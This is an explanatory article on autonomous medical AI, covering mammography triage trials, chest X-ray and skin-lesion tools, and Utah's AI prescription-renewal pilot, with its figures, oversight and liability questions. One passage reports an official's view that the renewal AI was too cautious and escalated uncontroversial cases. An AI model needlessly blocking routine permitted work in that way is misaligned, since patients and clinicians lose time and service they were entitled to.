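Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. They recalled a similar share of women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without). The safety net accounted for much of the gain. It appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

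The adjustment matters because PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the others. The unadjusted AI group therefore had a disproportionate number of easy images. Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to groups of readers who used both kinds of software, and got similar results with several other methods.

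The pathologists who tried Impetus re-examined in full the slides it had labeled negative. The German radiologists, by contrast, spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds on one with no AI prediction. Much of that difference is expected because the tagged images were easier.

Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at examinations the AI tagged as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 that the AI had also classified as normal. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so this is weak evidence of over-reliance. The AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2% versus 1.1%), which hardly suggests that radiologists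 were clearing the images without checking them.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Compared with the control group, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in the tagged group would have been missed at that screening, but radiologists had recalled 1,905 women to find them, about 95 for each cancer.

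### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial instead used the AI to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. It is the strongest of these studies because it randomised more than 105,000 women and followed them for two years.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used Transpara, a commercial AI system, to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

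Most designers try to prevent automation bias, but the Swedish team hoped to use it. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. The radiologists still didn't always follow the AI. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and in the interim analysis they recalled only 189 of 490. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer.

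*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the final figures for detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives those for sensitivity. An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

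| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it is unclear whether the AI prevented any. Even an equal rate would have been a good result, because AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings.

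None of this tests an AI acting alone, because a radiologist read every woman's images. What the last remaining reader contributed is clearest in the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

If the AI had filed every examination with a score of 9 or lower as normal, the programme would have missed 36 of its 244 cancers, or 15%. With the limit at 7, it would have missed six and still spared radiologists from reading three-quarters of the examinations.

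### AITIC: no reader for the lowest scores

AITIC, a Spanish trial, tested that limit with the same version of Transpara. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran it in Córdoba's screening programme between 2022 and 2024. They applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other, the AI classified examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

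| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without a human reader | 19,917 (63.6%) | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. It also recalled more women, and its recall rate failed the trial's test of being no worse than that of double reading.

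The additional cancers came from the examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, so they don't show that the clear images were safer without a human reader. Among the 19,917 examinations without a reader, the AI strategy missed 11 cancers that standard reading found. If two unaided radiologists had also read those examinations, the total would have been 239 cancers instead of 228. Leaving out the human readers therefore saved 39,834 readings but led to 11 late diagnoses, or about one for every 3,600 readings saved.

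The 11 women avoided this delay because the standard strategy picked them up. Every woman also had a standard double reading, so AITIC could measure the AI's independent decisions without making anyone depend on them. The double reading also prevented the trial from counting interval cancers under the AI strategy, as OncoDaily notes.

The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, presents the comparison more favourably. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. The 54 include every cancer that only the AI strategy found, but the 11 exclude those that radiologists working with the AI missed. Including them gives a like-for-like comparison of 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

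According to the same page, Transpara has neither FDA clearance nor European certification for autonomous use. Radiologists may use it only as a reading aid. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that Elías-Cabot's team itself called for more research on legal and safety questions before programmes stop reading low-risk images.

### How many cancers are among the "clear" mammograms?

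PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC all had people read the examinations that the AI considered clear, so their results can be compared.

| Study | Share the AI considered clear | Who read them | Cancers found among them | Cancers per 10,000 clear examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, both groups | 56.7% | Two radiologists | 45 | 1.7 |
| MASAI, interim | 76.2% | One radiologist | 6 | 2.0 |
| AITIC | 63.6% | Two radiologists, in the standard strategy | 11 | 5.5 |

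AITIC's higher rate is probably related to the type of image. Nearly half of the women had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers, and 9 of the 11 cancers were in this group. That is roughly 10 per 10,000 clear tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 2 per 10,000 clear ordinary mammograms. The AI strategy also found no more cancers than double reading in the tomosynthesis group, so no gain in detection offset the misses. A threshold that works for one type of image may be too loose for another, even with the same software.

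Studies of stored images give a wider range. In Norway, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* found that leaving mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 7 unread would remove 70.8% of the reading and miss 21 of 688 cancers found at screening, or 3.1%. In an earlier study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, leaving the lower-scoring half unread would have missed seven cancers, or 10.3%. Radiologists who looked at these seven again judged six to be clearly visible. The cancers an AI confidently misses are therefore not always borderline cases that a person would probably have missed too.

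### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Abnormal findings are more common on chest X-rays than on screening mammograms, especially in hospital patients, so an AI that must miss almost nothing can clear only a few images. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, with three chest radiologists providing the reference diagnosis.

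ChestLink recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, including 616 of the 617 with a critical finding. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have correctly reported 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself. It would also have reported ten abnormal X-rays as normal, so about one in 13 of its independent reports would have been wrong, though only one would have missed a critical finding. The 99.1% sensitivity sounds safer because it is calculated from all 1,100 abnormal X-rays rather than the 130 X-rays that no radiologist would have read.

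DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions taken through a magnifying lens. The health service uses it for patients urgently referred by general practitioners for possible skin cancer. If DERM classifies a lesion as benign, a clinic can discharge the patient without a dermatologist reviewing the case. In 2025 DERM received European certification in the highest risk class, and NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, conditionally recommended it for three years while clinics collect more evidence.

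The evidence review for NICE put DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer at about 96% and estimated that around half of patients could avoid seeing a dermatologist. If 60 of 1,000 referred patients had skin cancer, DERM would wrongly clear two or three of them among about 500 discharges, a far higher rate than in the mammography studies. Many skin cancers grow slowly, so a delay often does less harm than it would with breast cancer, but a missed melanoma can be fatal. Discharged patients also have no next screening appointment where the mistake could be found, so they have to notice that the lesion is changing and go back to their doctor.

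### Finding errors in images nobody read

Radiologists can check the AI by reading a random sample of the images it filed. This works for common errors, but cancers in screening are too rare for it to work. At AITIC's rate of 5.5 cancers per 10,000 examinations, a programme that read 5% of its 20,000 unread examinations would find about half a cancer on average. It would have to read about 5,400 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At PRAIM's rate, it would have to read more than 17,000.

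Rereading the images just below the threshold would probably find more cancers for the same effort, because the AI was least sure of those. It would not find tumours that the AI had confidently overlooked. Both methods depend on the radiologist seeing the cancer, and 10 of AITIC's 11 had been missed by one of the two readers.

Follow-up can find cancers that every reader missed. A screening programme can link its records to a cancer registry and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result. In the Danish cohort of *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, these made up 558 of 2,033 cancers, or 27.4%. Yet *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, found that two of the six studies reporting error rates counted only cancers found at screening. PRAIM's published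 results also leave out interval cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to include them.

Some tumours grow between screenings and others don't show up on a mammogram at all, so an interval cancer is not necessarily an error. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous images. To identify the AI's misses, radiologists have to review those images after the diagnosis, ideally mixed with normal ones so that they don't see a tumour merely because they expect one. A programme also needs a comparison group, as MASAI had, to know how many interval cancers would have occurred without the AI.

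By the time a programme knows how many cancers an AI version missed, it will probably have replaced that version. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. During the 20 months of PRAIM, by contrast, Vara updated its software ten times and the underlying AI models three times.

Stored images can shorten the wait. The Swedish team planned to keep MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run newer software on them and compare its scores with what later happened to the women. Such a test is incomplete for an AI that only assists, because radiologists may respond differently to the new scores. But if the AI files images by itself, researchers can count directly how many of the women with interval cancers the new version would have filed as normal, provided the stored images still resemble those from the machines now in use.

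## What happens when AI prescribes and refers the doubtful cases to a clinician?

A wrongly cleared mammogram harms a woman by delaying her treatment, but a wrong prescription can harm a patient as soon as she takes the drug. Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that US state and federal laws also restrict prescribing to licensed professionals. An AI can therefore prescribe only under an exception, and there are few. LaRocco and colleagues knew of only one published prospective trial, in transplant patients. Utah has since let an AI renew ordinary prescriptions.

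### A drug unless the physician objects

After a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's tissues. This is graft-versus-host disease, and its severe acute form can kill. Drugs that suppress the immune system help prevent it but leave the patient more open to infection, so doctors would like to give extra doses only to patients who are likely to become severely ill with the disease.

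Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, gave this decision to an algorithm called daGOAT for patients with half-matched donors. daGOAT monitored more than 140 changing measurements and prescribed the preventive drug, and the prescription stood unless a physician vetoed it. This is close to level II on the AMA's scale, in which the software announces an action and a clinician has a chance to cancel it.

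An earlier paper on the model, *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, gives the formula behind the score. In simplified form:

risk score = points for facts known around the transplant + points for each measurement in the past 14 days

The score ranks patients by their risk of severe disease over the next 14 days. Suppose a patient starts with 2 points and her recent blood tests add 3, for a total of 5. If her next results are better, the old ones drop out of the 14-day window and her score falls. The same test result can also add a different number of points in different weeks, because the immune system is rebuilding itself.

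This score measures how likely the patient is to fall ill, not how likely the prescription is to be right, which is what confidence has meant so far. Suppose the drug is worth giving above a 20% risk. A patient at 21% and one at 60% would both get it, although the first prescription is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A system with graded autonomy would prescribe for the second patient and refer the first to the physician. In the trial, the physician could veto either prescription.

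*Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* reports that most physicians and patients let the AI prescribe, even though they were free to change or decline its proposals. This shows that transplant doctors will work with such a system, at least in a trial, but not that they were right to. The records look the same whether a doctor checked a good prescription and agreed with it or didn't check it at all, and no doctor can keep 140 changing variables in mind to check whether the algorithm used them correctly.

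Outcomes are hard to interpret too. To find out whether daGOAT prevented severe disease, researchers need to compare its patients with similar patients treated without it. If those patients come from earlier years, any other improvement in transplant care will look like an effect of the AI. Even a perfectly matched comparison would test the drug and the algorithm together. If fewer patients fell ill, the drug alone might be the reason, and giving it to everybody, or letting doctors decide who gets it, might have worked as well. Only a trial in which doctors could prescribe the same drug without the algorithm would isolate what the AI added.

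### How Utah's pilot works

Utah's pilot uses AI for the more ordinary task of renewing prescriptions, for example when a patient with high blood pressure needs more of the same tablets. A law passed in 2024 allows the state's AI office to waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup, in October 2025, and the company began renewing prescriptions that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

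The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start a drug or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and ranges from vitamin C to blood thinners such as apixaban. The agreement excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs for ADHD. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also lists painkillers as excluded, but ibuprofen and naproxen are on the agreement's list, so this presumably refers to opioids.

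A renewal costs the patient $4 and goes roughly like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current prescription.
2. The AI checks the label against Surescripts, a prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it hands the case to a physician.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests her drug requires.
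4. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it.

The AI also has to escalate when the information conflicts, when the case is too complex or when the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one.

These are written rules, like the delegation criteria that Jia and colleagues proposed for bowel biopsies. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but gives no values, and it doesn't require Doctronic to show that the AI's confidence is calibrated. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the AI also defers when it is uncertain. Without a published threshold or calibration test, nobody outside the company can tell how uncertain the AI must be before it defers.

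Physicians' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals | When a physician looks | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the order goes to the pharmacy | Pre-filling |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | Acting alone, with every case reviewed |
| Three | All later ones | Afterwards, for 5–10% each month | Acting alone, with a sample reviewed |

The agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, but Medical Economics reports 250 decisions in each drug class. The second requirement is much stricter because the drug list has at least nine classes. Separate counts make sense because good decisions about antacids are no evidence of good decisions about blood thinners.

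Even 250 renewals without an error would be barely enough evidence to meet the 1.4% limit for acting alone in the earlier worked example, which used invented costs. They would give little assurance for a blood thinner, where the error that matters may affect one patient in a thousand. The agreement also requires Doctronic to track measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the levels needed to move to the next phase.

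### What do the pilot's figures count?

In early figures from the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians initially agreed with it 91% of the time. In October 2026, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports from this data that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals as safety concerns, and in those cases both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

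| Figure | Counted among | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 72% recommended, 28% escalated | Probably only cases that reached a decision | The AI |
| 91% initial agreement | AI decisions that physicians reviewed | Physicians supervising the pilot |
| Fewer than 600 completed | All 2,317 requests | The AI |
| 13 safety flags | Renewals that reviewers checked | Two physicians per case |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in one set of figures and completed at most 26% in the other. It may have become more cautious, but much of the gap could come from requests that never reached a decision. If the AI can't read a label or match it to the patient, it gives the patient an email address for technical support rather than referring them to a physician. Other patients presumably ask for a drug that isn't on the list or give up halfway. These requests would count towards the 2,317 but would be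 neither renewals nor escalations. So the figures don't show that the AI sent three-quarters of patients to a doctor.

The 91% agreement rate is also ambiguous because it could cover only renewals or all decisions. For every 100 cases, there were 72 renewals and 28 escalations. If the rate covers only the renewals, physicians objected to six or seven of them, which would be a warning about safety. If it covers all 100 decisions, they objected to nine, and all nine might have been escalations they considered unnecessary, in which case the complaint would be about wasted time. Doctronic has since reported 97%. The increase could reflect a better system, a different mix of cases, or counting agreement after a second review, which the state requires for every disagreement.

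The reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, and in phase one they confirm a decision the AI has already made, so some of their agreement may be over-reliance. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, there were no plans for an independent evaluation when the pilot began. By the autumn, the state had a more independent check, with ten volunteer clinicians reviewing the company's results.

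The 13 flags amount to a rate above 2% if reviewers checked only completed renewals, of which there were fewer than 600. The rate would be lower if they also checked escalated requests. A flag doesn't mean that a patient was harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk from disagreements "minor-to-moderate" at worst. But as long as physicians approve every renewal, they can stop the bad ones, so the lack of adverse events doesn't show what would happen without them.

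This limits what anyone can conclude about the AI acting alone. In July, Perrone reported that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to automate renewals fully soon. A drug group needs 1,250 cases to reach phase three. If only completed renewals count, no group could have reached phase three by the end of September, and at most two could have finished phase one. If every request counts, one group might have reached phase three. Either way, most of the published experience is with an AI that pre-fills orders for physicians to review.

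The sampling planned for phase three would also be slow to reveal problems at this volume. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is at most 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain six or seven. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, reviewers would find one about every seven or eight months. They would find more by concentrating on borderline cases, as with mammograms, and also on riskier drugs.

The state's AI office had no robust evidence of benefit in the spring either, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had anecdotes about the value of a service that works at night and in several languages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the office's director, Zach Boyd, thought the AI was too cautious and often sent doctors uncontroversial decisions. The state had meanwhile removed several drugs from the list over safety concerns, including one for irregular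 heartbeats.

The 12-month agreement ran out in late October 2026, although it allows one extension of up to a year. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients. By then Utah also had pilots with three other companies, Legion Health, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Legion may renew some psychiatric drugs. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that in October the state also authorised an AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case.

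### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued in their letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) that every refill calls for a clinical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose or may notice a side effect or a new drug interaction. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also objected that nobody had consulted the board.

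The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. It said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes. It also reminded the board members that their role was advisory and invited them to look at the data as they came in.

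The reply is convincing about phase one, but the board worried mainly about renewals that no physician assesses beforehand, which begin in phase two. For these renewals, the state relied on the escalation rules, regular visits to a physician, and its power to cancel the pilot. It could have addressed more of the board's objection by giving the board a say in whether to start the next phase. Perrone reports that a panel of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

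Part of the dispute is about how physicians renew prescriptions. Alan Smith, the board's chair, often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. Both are probably true, of different practices and drugs. A patient who uses the AI instead of seeing a doctor misses an examination and a conversation, but the AI may well ask more questions than a doctor who approves a list of requests between appointments. Some patients also have no doctor nearby. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug.

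Even the doctor with a list of requests usually has the patient's record. In May, Utah considered whether to require Doctronic's AI to have access to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of access against how much information clinicians across the country have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but patients taking a drug that requires regular blood tests still need them even if busy doctors don't look at the results.

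### Data the AI doesn't see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and two colleagues made this objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic quotes their central sentence: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They note that public materials don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. The agreement has the AI ask whether the patient has completed her blood tests, but this doesn't give it the results.

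A hypothetical patient takes sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Last week's blood test shows that her kidneys are getting worse, but nobody has told her yet. She feels well and truthfully reports that she has had her test and has no side effects. The label on her medicine matches the database, and no rule sends her case to a clinician, so the AI renews the drug. A physician who had seen the test result would have stopped to think before renewing it.

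Better calibration would not help this patient. Suppose that, among 100 people who give the same answers, two have a dangerous blood result. A perfectly calibrated AI reports 98% confidence that renewal is safe for all 100. It renews every prescription if the threshold for automatic renewal is 95%, and sends every patient to a physician if the threshold is 99%.

A rule could partly answer this objection by having the AI escalate every request for a drug such as levothyroxine or sacubitril-valsartan unless it has a recent laboratory report. Without access to records, the AI would escalate nearly all these requests, so in practice the state would have to connect it to the records or take the drugs off the list. The objection matters much less for an antihistamine or a vitamin, so it applies more to particular drugs than to AI renewals as a whole.

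A physician who reviews the AI's decision may miss what the AI missed. If she or the volunteer reviewers see only what the AI collected, they will approve the heart patient's renewal too, and their approval will count as agreement. Agreement rates can therefore be high even when the AI and its reviewers miss the same patients. A stronger test would compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full records, including later blood tests and hospital admissions.

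### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority for their views on AI agents that prescribe without a clinician's approval. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Of all respondents, 86% already used AI at work.

Few of them wanted AI to prescribe. Only 23.5% supported the most popular use, refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which was also the use closest to Utah's. Support fell to 14% for patients with complex conditions. No more than about 5% supported refills of high-risk drugs or new prescriptions of any kind.

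The survey then asked about escalation based on calibrated confidence. Of those who answered, 67.4% said that they would not permit AI to prescribe without it. This figure does not show how many would permit AI to prescribe with it, because the question offered four answers, from "not at all" to "to a great extent", and none was "I would not permit it in any case". A clinician who opposed AI prescribing altogether would probably have chosen the strongest answer, since they would not permit it without escalation either.

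The clinicians also compared two AI agents with one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much less safe) to 5 (much safer), where 3 means about the same. The agent with calibrated escalation scored 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06, so they considered uncalibrated escalation less safe than no escalation.

Simple arithmetic suggests, however, that referring cases at random does no harm, at least if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 prescriptions wrong and clinicians get 4% wrong. If the AI refers 200 cases at random, it makes 40 errors in the other 800 and clinicians make 8, for a total of 48, slightly fewer than the AI would make alone. If the 200 cases instead contain 35 of the AI's errors, the total falls to 23. Random referral does harm mainly when people trust it, for example if a hospital stops checking the other 800 prescriptions.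 The clinicians, who had no performance data to go by, may have had this risk in mind or may have reacted to the word "uncalibrated".

They also wanted to see different things depending on why the AI was unsure. In one scenario, several drugs were reasonable and the evidence didn't favour any of them (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the AI had seen few patients like this one (epistemic uncertainty).

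| What the clinician wants to see | Several reasonable drugs | Unfamiliar patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with the AI's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues had predicted that clinicians would want no recommendation for an unfamiliar patient, because any suggestion might mislead them. More clinicians did prefer no recommendation in that situation, but not a majority. The survey measured preferences and didn't test which display leads to better prescriptions. The AI would also have to detect which kind of uncertainty applies. As the fourth section described, models can assign high confidence to predictions about patients unlike any in their training data, and the AI would never refer such a case to the clinician.

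The researchers used email lists to recruit respondents, most of whom came from a single university hospital system. They expect some bias towards negative answers, since people with strong objections are more likely to respond to a survey on a divisive subject. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but only a very large bias could have reduced majority support for the simplest refills to the 23.5% measured.

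LaRocco and colleagues conclude that an AI that meets their conditions would look more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber. That depends on how many cases it escalates, since an AI that refers 5% of renewals to a clinician still does most of the prescribing. They also acknowledge a competing view that narrow limits on what the AI may do could provide safety without finely calibrated confidence. Utah has mostly taken that approach by restricting the AI to renewals from a fixed list.

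### Who should set the threshold?

No option won a majority among the surveyed clinicians on who should decide when the AI must escalate. Regulators, independent clinical boards and mixed-membership bodies that include patients together received 59.5%. Only 5.3% chose the AI company.

In Utah, Doctronic drafted the escalation protocol as part of its own proposal, which the state adopted as a schedule to the agreement after asking for changes. The head of the AI office must approve any amendment in writing. This gives the state a veto, but the company wrote the first version and knows far more about how the rules work in practice.

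Doctronic also has a financial reason to escalate fewer requests. It earns $4 from a renewal, but when the AI doesn't clear a request, the company may offer the patient a free video visit, for which it normally charges $39. So far, if Boyd is right, it has escalated too much, perhaps because the state and the press are watching. The incentive to escalate less will be stronger when the company has more patients and less scrutiny.

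A regulator has no such stake in each case, but it may not want to state how many unsafe renewals are acceptable in exchange for easier access. Individual clinicians know their patients, but if each sets their own threshold, the same patient could get an automatic renewal in one clinic and an appointment in another. A workable division would be for a public body to set the highest acceptable error rate for each class of drug, and for the company to show on an independent sample that its threshold keeps errors within that rate. Clinics could then set stricter thresholds.

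### Who is responsible for a wrong renewal?

When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient knows whom to complain about, and the physician can lose their licence and has an insurer to pay damages. Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties to an automated renewal: the developer, the physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. According to Nonalgorithmic, those terms deny a physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

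Under unusual provisions in the agreement with the state, a Doctronic physician can be the named prescriber for the AI's renewals without speaking to the patient, and the licensing division will not discipline that physician merely for being named. The agreement also exempts the company from the requirement that other telehealth services keep and provide the patient's medical record, although the company's proposal promises to log every decision. Injured patients keep their legal remedies against the company, and Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI. But a patient seeking those remedies may first have to overcome the terms of service, and she may not have the medical record that would help her show what went wrong.

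No court has settled how these provisions fit together. Mello, a Stanford scholar who has written about the pilot, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this was mostly because nobody had asked a court to decide. She considers most of the drugs on the list low risk and worries more about how quickly one approved use leads to others.

Clinicians in the survey rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible five parties would be if an AI prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. The parties were the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient. In every version of the scenario, the clinicians gave organisations more responsibility on average than individuals. The patient always got the least, even though the survey stated that she had consented to the use of AI. Doctronic's terms, by contrast, rely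 on the patient's consent to limit what she can claim.

This result needs some care because the respondents were judging their own profession. The average for individuals also understates how much responsibility respondents assigned to clinicians, because it combines the clinician with the patient, whom hardly anybody blamed.

The differences between the stories are small but more informative. When the AI acted without escalating, respondents blamed the company 0.29 points more if the AI had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When it escalated and the clinician agreed with it, they blamed the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had been confident. LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI reports low confidence. This is plausible because a doctor who approves a doubtful prescription knows the risk she is taking. But an AI that escalates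 only when its confidence is low would not have sent her the confident case.

Several clinicians wrote that they would refuse to use AI if they had to answer for its mistakes, and one suggestion was to pay them for taking on the liability. Payment would at least recognise review as work, but the reviewer would still have neither the missing blood test nor the time to look for it.

A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go beyond Utah's temporary waiver. It would allow an AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if states and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it. When LaRocco and colleagues wrote, the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. They object that the bill grants more autonomy than either their conditions or the clinicians they surveyed would support. Calling an AI a practitioner also makes it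 unclear who is responsible for its errors. When a board suspends a dangerous doctor, it stops one person from prescribing, but suspending an AI would stop the service for every patient who depends on it, including those who have no other way to renew a prescription.

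## Do pre-filled answers help clinicians or mislead them?

Pre-filled renewals like Utah's protect patients only if the physician notices the wrong ones, and seeing a proposed answer can make them harder to notice.

Suppose a child has been vomiting since yesterday, and the AI has entered "stomach virus" as the diagnosis. With an empty form, the physician would start from the child's symptoms. Now she starts from the virus and looks for evidence against it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Accepting the entry takes one click, while replacing it means working out another diagnosis and typing it in. Because a virus would explain the vomiting, she may stop there (*premature closure*) and never ask about thirst or weight loss, which could point to a dangerous complication of diabetes.

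If the child does have a virus, the pre-filled answer helps the physician reach the right answer sooner. So the value of pre-filling depends on how often the AI is right, how often she would have been right without it, and how many of its errors she still catches.

### Default orders change behaviour without any AI

Hospitals were pre-filling orders using simple rules long before they had AI. Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to offer a hepatitis C test to certain inpatients. At two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, clinicians first received an alert to order the test or give a reason for not doing so. The hospitals then replaced the alert with a pre-ticked box in the set of orders that clinicians complete for each new patient. Clinicians who unticked the box still had to give a reason.

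Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, randomised which hospital switched first from an alert to a pre-ticked order for hepatitis C screening. Across 7,634 patients, clinicians ordered the test for 42.4% with the alert and 80.5% with the ticked box. The law was the same under both designs, so a change in medical opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. But the new design also saved clicks and put the test in a form that clinicians were already using, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the tick.

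Another hospital made a platelet count the default order after a blood transfusion, then tested the default by removing it. The review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reports that the share of patients with an order for the test rose from 7% to 59.4% after the default was introduced, and fell to 7.5% after it was removed. Clinicians apparently accepted the test while it was the default, but didn't come to think of it as something they should order themselves.

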